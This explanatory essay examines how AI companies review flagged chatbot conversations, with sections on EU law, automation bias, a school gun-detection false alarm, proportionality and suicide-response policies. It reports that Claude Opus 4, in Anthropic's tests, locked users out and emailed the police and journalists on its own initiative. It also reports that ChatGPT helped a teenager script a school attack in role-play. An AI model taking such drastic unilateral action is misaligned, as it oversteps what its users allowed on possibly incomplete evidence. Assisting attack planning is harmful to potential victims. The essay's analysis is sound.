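Two European laws come close to defining real human review. One is Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A police referral very probably has such effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain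 human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

European data protection regulators say in their guidance on Article 22 that a company can't avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having somebody approve whatever the system decides. They expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By analogy, a danger score might count as the decision if reviewers almost always followed it, though a court might treat an emergency differently from credit.

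Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. These people must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine. For certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or bodies, Article 14 normally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. That would be a sensible rule for referrals to the police too, when there is time.

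A chatbot company's monitoring probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so Article 14 is a benchmark for it rather than an obligation. Neither article sets a minimum review time per case. Both mainly concern the relationship between a person and a machine, so they do little for a reviewer who correctly overrules the software and is then overruled by an executive.

### A review chain, step by step

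OpenAI's published account of its review process gives no time limits for police referrals and no rule for what happens when staff disagree or are asleep. Less is known about Anthropic's process. Business Today describes a single reviewer who judged the Florida "diary" threat credible and reported it, while other accounts mention a review team.

OpenAI's head of youth and families said that full-time employees review all flagged content before parents are alerted, and that the company aims to notify parents within an hour of the prompt, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Common Sense Media, a child-safety organisation, tested the alerts by linking a dozen teen accounts to parents' accounts. Its testers spent up to an hour writing to ChatGPT about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and no alert arrived. OpenAI replied that alerts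 may not work for a few hours after a parent links an account, and that a technical fault may also have caused a delay. The test therefore doesn't show how often alerts fail in accounts linked long ago, but a family that links an account during a crisis could also go without alerts for the first few hours.

The table shows how a company could fill in the missing rules. The times are illustrative and suit a threat that may be only hours away.

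| Role | Question | Time allowed | If colleagues disagree | Absence and nights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | Could this be a real danger to life? | 15 minutes from the flag | Anyone who wants to escalate may do so alone | Staffed shifts at all hours |
| Specialist investigator | Who is the user, and is there a target, a weapon or a plan? | 30 minutes | A second investigator must agree before the case is closed | One investigator always on duty |
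| Clinician or threat assessor | How likely is this person to act, and what might calm or provoke them? | 20 minutes | Both opinions go to the decision-maker | On call; the case moves on after 10 minutes without an answer |
| Lawyer | May the company disclose this, and to whom? | 15 minutes, alongside the assessor | Can block a disclosure only by naming the law it would break | On call; written advice covers clear emergencies |
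| Named decision-maker | Should the company refer, alert, keep watching or close the case? | 10 minutes | Decides, and writes down why | Two named deputies, then the investigator on duty |

Suppose that at 11.10 p.m. a man who has lost his job tells a chatbot that the 6 a.m. shift at his old warehouse will be sorry they turned up. By 11.25 the first reviewer has read the rest of the conversation, found no sign that he is joking or writing fiction, and escalated the case to an investigator. The investigator finds that the man asked last week which entrance the morning staff use and uploaded a photograph of a pistol. By 11.55 the investigator also has the name of the warehouse and the town where the man lives.

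The threat assessor worries about the combination of a grievance, a weapon and a fixed time. She also notices that the man has written about wanting to die, which the police would need to know before they knock on his door. Meanwhile, the lawyer confirms that the emergency exception covers a report to the local police. At 12.25 a.m., more than five hours before the shift starts, the decision-maker calls the police.

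Only one of these five people decides whether the danger justifies a referral. Requiring all five to approve could lose most of the real cases. If each person would approve 80% of real cases and their mistakes were independent, only about 33% would get through (0.8⁵). Fewer would be lost if they tended to miss the same cases.

Letting any one of the five reviewers refer a user alone creates the opposite problem of too many wrongful referrals. If each of them would wrongly refer 2% of the harmless users they saw, together they would refer nearly 10%. It is better to make cases easy to escalate and serious cases harder to close, and to leave the referral itself to one well-informed person.

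The rules for absence are needed because, without them, an unanswered message has the same effect as a decision to do nothing. Automatic referral when time runs out would also be dangerous, since the police would then visit people because a lawyer had missed a call. Under the rules in the table, if someone doesn't respond in time, authority passes to the next named person, who still has to make a judgement.

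Night cover is expensive. Keeping one post filled for all 168 hours of a week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. A company with OpenAI's workload can hardly do without night cover. Rijo reported a quarterly total that works out at more than two police referrals a day, and staff must also have considered cases that they decided not to refer. A school can't keep reviewers on duty around the clock, but it can at least state who answers the phone after hours.

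### Deferring to the machine

Even a well-staffed review chain fails if reviewers mostly go along with the software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in aviation and monitoring tasks, automation bias has led people both to act on a system's bad advice and to overlook problems it failed to flag. A threat reviewer could make the first mistake by upholding a false flag, and the second by skimming over a worrying message because the software had flagged a different one.

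Researchers can measure how often people accept a machine's mistake by asking them to judge a case alone and then showing them the machine's answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes the usual measure, which is how often people abandon a correct judgement for a wrong suggestion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar design to compare cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. The rate of switching to a wrong recommendation was 3.9% in one group and 9.0% in the other.

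Even low rates matter when there are many flags. In the example in the previous section, the first reviewers wrongly passed on 1% of a million harmless users, or 10,000 people. If deference raised that to 4%, the specialists would receive 40,000 harmless users. The experiment doesn't show that this would happen, because its participants weren't reviewing threats. There seems to be no published experiment on people who do.

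Predictions about crime are a closer comparison. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which participants read the files of defendants awaiting trial, some with an algorithm's risk score and some without. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. Participants anchored on the score, starting from it and adjusting too little. Expertise doesn't remove the problem, since dermatologists in a 2020 study cited in the same work became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

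Expertise may reduce automation bias a good deal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, where workers have a reason to finish quickly and little stake in the answer. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind.

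Professional threat reviewers should therefore do better than the typical participant. However, according to the survey, automation bias can be stronger when people have to make predictions, because prediction is harder. Predicting whether a stranger will commit murder is very hard, and reviewers rarely learn whether they were right.

In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably. In a threat queue, this bias could lead reviewers to dismiss too many flags or too few. If dismissing a flag takes one click and escalating it takes a two-page form, tired reviewers will probably dismiss too many.

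Companies can fix that fairly cheaply by making both choices take the same amount of work. They can also hide the software's score until the reviewer has recorded a first opinion, although knowing that the software flagged the conversation would still influence the reviewer somewhat. Giving reviewers more time is also worthwhile, because they can't weigh messages they haven't read, but *Stuck on Suggestions* reports mixed findings on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse.

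### The crisp packet in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old was sitting with teammates outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, holding a bag of crisps. Omnilert, a system that searches the school's camera images for guns, flagged him. About eight police cars arrived. He told WMAR that officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him (*State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*).

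Reviewers had already caught the mistake. The timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025):

- **7.04 p.m.** Omnilert sends an alert for review.
- **7.05 to 7.06.** Two school safety officials and a safe-schools facilitator who works with the county police look at the image and cancel the alert.
- **7.17.** The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it is after hours, that officer calls the local precinct.
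- **7.23.** The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

The people assigned to check the image rejected the alert within two minutes. Human review worked as intended here, and the system depends on it heavily. Omnilert had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police, according to The Baltimore Banner's account of an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education.

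The process failed after the review. Fifteen people received the notification, five in the school system and ten in the police department. Most had no part in deciding whether the alert was real, and the school system says it notifies them only "for awareness". But once notified, the principal could call a police officer, and so could in practice start a police response without the reviewers.

The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation came in another text, which the inspector general found someone could overlook while zooming in on the student's hand on a phone. The principal also tried to contact the safety staff, in line with the district's procedure, but noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the grounds.

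The resource officer could also have stopped the response by checking with the safety office before calling the precinct. The precinct could have checked too, as its own department had a facilitator involved in cancelling the alert. Each handover made the claim sound more certain. The software had flagged a possible gun, but by the time officers set out, they were responding to a report of a person with a weapon. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that the police defended their actions.

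The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use the Omnilert app so everyone sees alerts in the same format, and train school executives and police together on the procedure twice a year. Investigators heard that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but could not verify this because nobody produced attendance records. The district said it would adopt the recommendations and had retrained administrators and police in November.

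These changes address the missed text but only part of the larger problem. According to WMAR, the inspector general also found that the district loses control of the alert notifications once the police are involved. A cancellation should therefore replace the original alert on every screen, and a police dispatcher should have the phone number of the reviewer on duty. Officers could still set out at once and learn on the way that three people had looked at the picture and seen no gun.

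The student's grandfather believes racial bias played a part, since the student is Black. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software detects objects and does not use race or gender. But software can make more mistakes about one group without using race as an input, and checking for this would require comparing its false alarms across groups. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about a white student, which is a question about the human decision rather than the software.

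### OpenAI's argument over ten cases

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI staff disagreed about cases they reviewed together, unlike the Maryland reviewers, who agreed with one another but whose message got lost. Mint, relaying a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that people from investigations, operations, product policy and legal met and went through about ten cases to settle when the company should refer a user to the police.

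The investigators wanted to refer far more users than OpenAI was referring at the time. The lawyers argued for more privacy, as Sam Altman had reportedly also done inside the company. The cases included the Tennessee pupil, whom OpenAI had already reported, and the Texas teenager who role-played a school attack, which OpenAI's leaders decided not to report.

Both sides had a reasonable point, and a company benefits from hearing both. Investigators read the worst conversations all day and would have to live with having stayed silent about a killer. Lawyers think about the innocent teenager whose home the police might visit, and about what the company promised its users. But the lawyers' argument, at least as reported, was largely about how much privacy users deserve. That is a question of values, and a legal team has no special authority on it, although it does have authority on whether the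 law permits a disclosure.

Ten cases are also very few to build a rule on, especially if people discuss them aloud and hear the boss's opinion before giving their own. It would be better for each person to judge every case alone, in writing, before the meeting. The company could then compare how often two investigators agree with how often an investigator agrees with a lawyer. If the investigators agree with each other less often, the criteria are too vague, and moving the threshold won't fix that.

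In the Texas case, ChatGPT had played along for hours, advising the teenager where to enter the building and what to say when the police arrived. A referral could have given the police a record of the company's own product helping to script a massacre. The reporting doesn't show that this influenced the decision. But a company in that position has a reason to stay silent that is unrelated to the danger, so the person who decides should be as independent as possible of anyone responsible for the product's reputation.

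Accounts differ on who that person was at OpenAI. The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge allege that Altman and the global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, approve decisions about police referrals. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, denies that Lehane was involved and told NPR that the investigators and the legal department both report to him. If so, a disagreement between the two teams can at least reach one identifiable person, but his responsibility for the company's strategy leaves much of the conflict of interest in place.

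Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, thinks the police rather than the company should decide whether a threat is credible (SFist, 2026). He has a strong point, because the police can find out whether someone owns a gun or whether officers have been to the house before. But they can judge only the cases they receive, so the company still has to choose which ones to send. If it sent every case that its first reviewers found worrying, weak reports would slow the police down, as they already do in work on child abuse images. In the workable version of Marple's idea, companies ask whether a threat is plausible enough for the police to check, without trying to prove that it is real.

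### What the work does to reviewers

Reviewers spend their days reading about murder, suicide and abuse, and some also look at pictures. Content moderators at social networks have done similar work for years, and in 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health.

Threat reviewers also carry the burden of the decision itself. Kwon told NPR that they may have to make a choice "they'll think about for the rest of their lives". This is easy to believe, though he said it while defending his company against lawsuits. A moderator who wrongly leaves a violent video online can take it down the next day, but a reviewer who wrongly dismisses a threat may learn of the mistake from the news. Reviewers may also never find out that they were wrong to send the police to a teenager's home.

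Better software can reduce some of the exposure. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a classifier for child abuse images that flagged 48% fewer images in early tests while finding the same number of abusive ones, according to *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) in The Indian Express. Reviewers would open about half as many images but see just as many abusive ones, closer together, so the classifier would mostly save them time. It also scores each image, which can warn reviewers what to expect but might influence their verdict.

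Without any new technology, companies can also limit the hours anyone spends on the worst material, blur images until a reviewer chooses to see them, and pay for counselling that is kept confidential from managers. It would probably also help to tell reviewers what happened after a referral, when the police are willing to say. These measures matter for reviewers' judgment as well as their welfare, because a reviewer who has become numb may dismiss real threats, and one who is frightened of missing another killer may refer everybody.

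Contractors may have less protection than employees. Business Today mentions reports that contractors who check the accuracy of edits made by Microsoft Copilot's image editor have received sexual, disturbing or potentially illegal material. These contractors can come across a threat to life without the training to assess it or a colleague to pass it to, so even staff who aren't threat reviewers need to know whom to tell.

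### Should the model contact the authorities itself?

People currently decide whether to report a threat, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*. A chatbot could in principle make reports itself if the company gave it a way to send messages.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, showed that a model may try to contact the authorities itself. The testers put the model in invented workplaces where its users were doing something seriously wrong, and gave it access to computer tools and instructions along the lines of "take initiative". Under those conditions it frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or emailing the police and journalists. In one test, it found signs that a fictional drug company was falsifying clinical-trial data and wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration.

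These tests involved corporate wrongdoing and unusual instructions, so they are weak evidence of what a model would do with an angry teenager in an ordinary chat. But they show that a model with the right tools may act on whatever evidence it has been given. Anthropic warned that this could misfire when the evidence was incomplete or misleading.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants the model to behave. In it, Anthropic accepts that Claude could in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, once it has exhausted other options. For now, however, Anthropic wants Claude to basically rule this out, because it thinks Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for dealing with reports from an AI. Claude should still point people to emergency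 services when a life is at risk.

The best argument for going further is speed. The illustrative chain above takes 75 minutes, while a model could send a message in seconds. But speed may help little. In the Florida State University case, none of the accused student's reported questions was a threat, so a model could have stopped him only by calling the police about lawful questions on guns and past shootings, which many other people also ask.

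Malicious users could also abuse a model that was able to call the police. Anyone who got into another person's account could type a threat and have armed officers sent to that person's home. A human reviewer might notice that the writing style had changed or that the login came from a new place. Developers could train software to check for these signs too, so this objection to letting a model call the police may weaken as models improve.

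Accountability is harder to fix. If the model alone decides, no one has read the case or can explain the decision to the person whose door the police broke down. In Europe, Article 22 of the GDPR would also prohibit leaving the decision to the model unless one of its exceptions applied. These problems would remain even if the model were as accurate as the whole human chain.

When a conversation turns dangerous, the model can urge the user to call for help while the detection system moves the case to the top of the queue and phones the investigator on duty. If the danger is clear, the investigator can then call the police within minutes. This takes a little longer than an automatic call, but a person will have read the messages before officers set out.

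## Choosing a response in proportion to the risk

A reviewer who believes that a danger is real still has to decide what to do about it, and calling the police is only one option. *Proportionality* is the requirement that a response suit its aim, be no harsher than needed, and be justified by the risk. Courts in Canada, Germany and many other countries apply it when a government limits somebody's rights. They usually ask four questions:

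1. Does the response have a legitimate aim?
2. Is it suitable, meaning that it can actually achieve that aim?
3. Is it necessary, or would something milder work just as well?
4. Does it strike a fair balance between the good it is likely to do and the harm?

A response has to pass all four questions. The test doesn't bind a private company as it binds a government, but its questions fit a company's choice well. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she can't go on, and the company considers sending the police. Saving her life is a legitimate aim, but protecting the company from a lawsuit is not. A visit is suitable only if officers can find her and are likely to make her safer. If a friend next door could keep her just as safe, the visit is unnecessary. Even without such a friend, the visit may fail the fourth question, because she may be in little danger and officers at the door may terrify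 her.

### From a helpline message to a police referral

The table lists the main responses, roughly from mildest to harshest.

| Response | What it can achieve | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline message | Shows the user where to find help, and nobody else learns anything | The user may feel brushed off |
| Ended chat | Stops the chatbot from feeding a fixation | May abandon someone in a crisis |
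| Suspension or ban | Takes the service away for a time or for good | The user may move to a place where nobody is watching |
| Alert to a parent or chosen contact | Brings in someone who can visit, listen or lock up a gun | The contact may panic, punish the user or be the cause of the distress |
| Crisis team | Sends mental-health workers to talk to the person | There may be no team nearby, or it may arrive too late |
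| Police welfare check | Lets officers find out whether the person is safe | A confrontation or a forced hospital admission |
| Police referral over a threat to others | Lets the police investigate and stop an attack | Arrest, prosecution and a lasting record |

The order is only approximate. For a teenager with a violent father, an alert to the parents could be worse than a visit from a crisis team. A welfare check and a referral can also begin with the same phone call. Whether the company describes a person who needs help or one who threatens others, the police decide how to respond.

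Even a helpline message can be an unsuitable response if the chatbot's other replies make things worse. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, had an AI model play six invented people in suicidal crisis, from a teenager to an elderly person, in 960 conversations with chatbots. The person had suicidal thoughts in every conversation and also had a plan in half of them. Another AI model marked harmful behaviour in the replies, such as agreeing that the person's situation was hopeless.

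It found at least one instance in nearly half of the conversations with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, though these were mostly isolated lapses. The companion apps Character.AI and Replika, which people use for friendship or romance, averaged about 15 instances per conversation. They were also much more likely to glorify suicide or provide methods once the person had a plan, which is when good advice matters most. OpenAI made the marking model, so there is reason for some caution about its favourable marks for OpenAI's own chatbot, but the gap between the companion apps and the safest chatbots is large.

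A chatbot's safeguards can also weaken over a long conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT might suggest a helpline when someone first mentioned suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that broke its safety rules.

Common Sense Media, the child-safety organisation that tested OpenAI's parental alerts, also wrote 201 prompts that child psychiatrists agreed should lead to a crisis response. According to Engadget, ChatGPT gave a hotline number for 33% of them before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, and the new version gave one for only 23%. However, Raj reports in *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* that the share of replies naming any medical resource barely changed, falling from 77% to 74%. A reply that tells a teenager to see a doctor can be good without a hotline number, but about a quarter of the replies named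 no medical resource.

### How likely must the harm be?

A simple rule from decision theory shows how the threshold for acting depends on the response. Let *p* be the probability that the harm will happen if nobody acts, *b* the harm averted by acting rightly, and *c* the harm done by acting needlessly. Acting has an expected benefit of *p* × *b* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*. The benefit is larger when

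*p* > *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*)

Suppose a needless police visit does 1 unit of harm and a justified one averts 20 units. The company should then request a visit if the probability of harm is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. A helpline message helps much less often, so it might avert only 1 unit on average, but a needless one does perhaps 0.001 units of harm, so the threshold for sending one is about 0.1%.

These values are invented, but they show why the same evidence can justify one response and not another. For a group of flagged users, *p* is the positive predictive value of the flags. The model tested on discharged American veterans had a positive predictive value of 1.6% over 180 days. With the numbers above, that value would justify a message to everyone the model flagged but not a police visit.

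A company can also use the rule to check what its own policy implies. Sending the police when the risk is 1% makes sense only if a justified visit averts at least 99 times as much harm as a needless one causes. People may find that ratio easier to debate than whether a case "feels serious".

However, the rule only compares a response with doing nothing. A harsher response also has to be better than a milder one. Suppose that an alert to a friend averts 15 units of harm when the danger is real and does 0.1 units when it isn't. If the probability of harm is 10%, the two options compare as follows:

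- Police visit: (0.1 × 20) − (0.9 × 1) = 1.1 units of net benefit
- Alert to a friend: (0.1 × 15) − (0.9 × 0.1) = 1.41 units

The probability of danger is well above the 4.8% threshold for a visit, but the alert is still the better choice. Compared with the alert, a visit averts 5 more units of harm if the danger is real and causes 0.9 more units if it isn't. The visit is therefore better only if the probability of danger is above 0.9 ÷ 5.9, or about 15%.

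This goes slightly further than the legal question about necessity, which rules out a harsher response only if a milder one would work just as well. In this example, the alert works less well than the visit, so a court could find the visit necessary but still reject it at the fourth question because the small gain doesn't justify the extra harm.

### Rights are not just costs

Many people would reject this arithmetic even if someone could supply the right numbers. If an attack were 10,000 times as bad as a needless police visit, the threshold would be about 0.01%, and the police could visit 10,000 innocent people for every real case. Each of those people could fairly object that officers should not come to their home, even to protect a stranger, without good reason to suspect them in particular.

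A single average value of *c* for everyone would also understate the harm a visit can do to some people. Saltz and Leibowicz heard from people they consulted that emergency intervention can be especially fraught for minority groups who face a higher risk of police violence.

Giving violations of rights much more weight in the rule would raise the threshold, but a terrible enough imagined attack would still outweigh them if that weight were finite. It seems better to use rights to rule out some responses first. A company could refuse to send the police to anyone unless specific facts about that person point to a serious danger, and then use the rule to choose among the remaining responses.

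When the feared outcome is suicide, a mistaken visit harms the person it was meant to save, so the objection that the company is sacrificing one person for another doesn't apply. But an adult can still say that they should decide who knows about their despair.

### OpenAI's rules on suicide

OpenAI gave that last point the most weight in August 2025, when it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. Three weeks later, in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025), its chief executive announced an exception for minors. If a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the user's parents. If it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities.

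OpenAI's approach closely follows the necessity question, since it would turn to the authorities only after trying the milder step of contacting a parent. But it can usually reach a parent only if the family has linked their accounts. OpenAI could therefore go straight to the authorities about a teenager who has never told anyone they use ChatGPT.

The same thing could happen to some adults. OpenAI estimates users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, and Altman wrote that it would treat users as under 18 when in doubt. An adult mistaken for a teenager would have no linked parent, so applying the policy literally could send the authorities to someone they would not be sent to under OpenAI's adult policy. A reviewer should therefore confirm the user's age before relying on the exception. It is unclear whether OpenAI now applies the exception, because its April 2026 description of its procedures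 covers alerts to parents but not this further step.

Critics have compared OpenAI's policy for adults with a therapist's duties. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) described a 29-year-old woman who asked ChatGPT to help with her suicide note. The chatbot did not encourage her to kill herself, but it also did not report that she was in danger, which Axios said a human therapist would have had to do.

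That simplifies the law. Therapists' duties differ between American states and often leave them a choice of steps between talking and calling the police, such as agreeing a safety plan, calling a relative or arranging a hospital bed. By contrast, in August 2025 ChatGPT could offer an adult little more than sympathy and a phone number.

### Parents and trusted contacts

In May 2026 OpenAI added an intermediate option for adults. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

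- The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept.
- If software later detects signs of a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to begin the conversation.
- Trained staff review the case, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour.
- If they agree that the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short notice with a request to check in, but no part of the conversation.

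The design does well on proportionality because the user has consented in advance and chosen the contact, and the warning gives someone who was writing a story a chance to explain. But someone who wants to die could respond to the warning by removing the contact, which users can do at any time. OpenAI has not explained whether removing the contact at that point would stop the alert.

A larger problem is that the feature does nothing for people who haven't set it up. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found that ChatGPT did not mention it to a new user during sign-up. When NPR reporters and producers asked about it in voice mode, the chatbot at first suggested they were thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature had seen "good adoption" but gave no figures. It also said that ChatGPT may suggest the feature when a user who is typing seems to be in serious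 distress.

By then it may be too late for some users. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. Someone who believes this has little reason to nominate a contact. But people in support groups run by another psychologist, Ursula Whiteside, had asked for an arrangement like this that they could set up while thinking clearly. OpenAI could serve both groups better by offering the feature to every adult at sign-up, as a doctor's surgery asks new patients for an emergency contact.

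Whether a parental alert is safe for a teenager depends partly on the parent. An alert can expose a pupil's sexuality to a hostile family, as an advocate in Durham, North Carolina, said a school alert had done. In August 2025, OpenAI was considering letting teenagers name a trusted emergency contact, with parental oversight. For some teenagers, an aunt or a teacher might be a much safer contact than a parent, but a parent who was the source of the trouble could use that oversight to veto the choice.

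OpenAI has since widened the alerts from self-harm to violence, so parents with linked accounts also learn when the company deactivates a teenager's account over violent threats or acts (OpenAI, *Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, 2026). This helps because a parent can lock up guns, notice changes in behaviour and find a doctor, none of which the company can do. Other companies use simpler triggers. Meta announced in February 2026 that Instagram would alert parents when a teenager repeatedly searches for terms related to suicide or self-harm (Business Standard, *OpenAI to alert 'Trusted Contact' if it detects potential self-harm risk*).

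OpenAI's alerts may not arrive reliably. Common Sense Media received none in its tests of up to an hour. Raj reports that it received only four across several weeks of wider testing, some of them hours or days after the first message that showed a crisis.

OpenAI says alerts take a few hours to start working after a parent links an account, but this explains only part of the result. Common Sense Media says some of its accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. It received alerts only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. Perhaps OpenAI's software flags a user only after it detects a pattern, which would reduce false alarms but miss a teenager who first mentions suicide on the night of an attempt. Reviewers may also have dismissed some of the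 conversations because the test accounts were fictional and the conversations looked artificial.

California's Adam's Law, named after a 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI over his suicide, takes effect in July 2027. Its requirements include parental alerts, referrals to crisis services and checks on users' ages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). Common Sense Media sponsored the law, and OpenAI endorsed it.

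### What a police visit or forced admission can do

Facebook tried a harsher approach to suicide risk years before OpenAI had to choose one. In 2017 it announced software that scanned users' content and scored each item for suicide risk. If the score was very high, Facebook might contact the police and help them find the user, according to The Regulatory Review's *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (2019). The Petrie-Flom Center (2018), a health-law centre at Harvard, reported that the system had led to more than 100 welfare checks in one month. Crisis Text Line, a text-message counselling service affiliated with Facebook, had sent police or other responders to users' homes more than 11,500 times.

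These numbers measure how often responders went out but not how often they saved anyone. Marks (2019) argued in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* that little was known about whether such systems were safe or effective. He warned that they could lead to needless confinement, confrontations with police and even a higher risk of suicide. In later slides, *Medical Versus Social AI Based Suicide Prediction*, he recommended that companies link predictions only to "soft touch" responses and avoid "firm hand" ones.

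In *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don't Let the Perfect be the Enemy*, James Toomey defended Facebook, calling it misguided and alarmist to demand that the company's software follow the same rules as medicine. He has a point that an imperfect system could still save lives. But defending the system this way requires evidence that it does more good than harm, and there seems to be no published study of what happened to the people whom police visited because of an automated flag. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* likewise says it is unknown how automated monitoring of people who contact crisis services affects police involvement and forced treatment.

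There is better evidence on involuntary admission to a psychiatric hospital, one possible result of a police visit. Emanuel, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and her co-authors studied it by using the fact that some physicians order it more readily than others. If chance largely decides which physician a patient sees, researchers can compare similar patients whose treatment differed only because they saw different physicians.

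The study looked at judgement calls, cases in which some physicians would have admitted the patient and others would not. In the three months after the evaluation, forced admission nearly doubled both the risk of death by suicide or overdose and the risk of a violent-crime charge. *FAQ about Involuntary Hospitalization* puts the increase in charges at 2.6 percentage points, or about one extra charge for every 38 people admitted. Part of the explanation may be that people can lose a job or a home while they are in hospital.

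The result applies only to judgement calls, which Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, estimates made up about 43% of evaluations. It does not cover patients whom almost every physician would admit. The method also assumes that stricter physicians affect patients only by admitting more of them. If they differ in other ways, such as the treatment they prescribe, the estimate could be wrong. deBoer argues in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky* that the study should be retracted.

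When police visit someone because of a chatbot conversation, the case will often be a judgement call, since the messages look alarming but the person may seem calm by the time a physician sees them. If the result is even roughly right, *b* in the decision rule would be negative for these cases, because acting would harm even people who were truly at risk. Better prediction software wouldn't help, because no probability of suicide, however high, could justify a response that made suicide more likely.

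Harsh responses can also discourage people from asking for help. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people with experience of suicidal crises avoid helplines because they fear being held in hospital. A company that applies the rule one user at a time will miss this effect, because a police visit to one person can frighten others who hear about it. NPR estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. If fear of the police stopped 1% of them from doing so, at least 10,000 people a week would lose an outlet. Some might turn to a friend instead, but others would tell nobody.

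### When death is near

Suppose a man writes that he has taken an overdose, and then stops replying. A helpline number won't help him, and a friend who sees an alert in the morning will be too late. Saving his life is a legitimate aim, sending an ambulance is a suitable way to do it, and nothing milder would work. The harm of a mistaken call is small compared with the harm of leaving him to die. The study of forced admission doesn't count against sending the ambulance, because he needs emergency medical care whatever a psychiatrist might later decide.

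Suicidal crises often pass, which is a reason to intervene even if one believes that adults have a right to end their lives. Saltz and Leibowicz note that people can move towards a crisis and back to stability within a single conversation, and most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. Saving the man therefore probably gives him what he will want later, even if he doesn't want it that night.

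One reason for caution with people who are only thinking about suicide is that their crisis may be over before anyone reaches them. Marks's advice to use only gentle responses is sound for these users, and for anyone whom software has merely rated as high-risk. It is too strict for someone who says an attempt is under way.

OpenAI's policy for adults had the same weakness in August 2025. It concerned law enforcement, so it did not strictly rule out calling an ambulance, but the company does not appear to have committed to calling one. Responders may also need the police to locate the user. A narrow exception for attempts in progress would reduce other users' privacy only slightly and would send help only to people who had said they were already dying. Some of those messages would be false, but an unarmed ambulance crew can usually establish that quickly.

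### Ending the chat

OpenAI's October 2026 plan is near the mild end of the range. It would end chats in which a user fixates on violence or on seriously harming another person, and pause accounts whose chats are repeatedly ended. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is also working on alerts to tell parents about these pauses.

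Ending the chat does address one danger, that the chatbot itself may make things worse. ChatGPT played along for hours with the Texas teenager who imagined attacking his school, and it could not have done so if the conversation had ended after ten minutes. A mistake also does little harm, because a crime novelist who is wrongly cut off can start a new chat. The decision rule would therefore allow ChatGPT to end a chat on fairly weak evidence.

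It isn't clear that ending the conversation achieves more than a firm refusal, because a user who is planning an attack can start a new chat or open another company's chatbot. A model that refuses to discuss weapons can still keep talking, ask what has happened and suggest someone to call.

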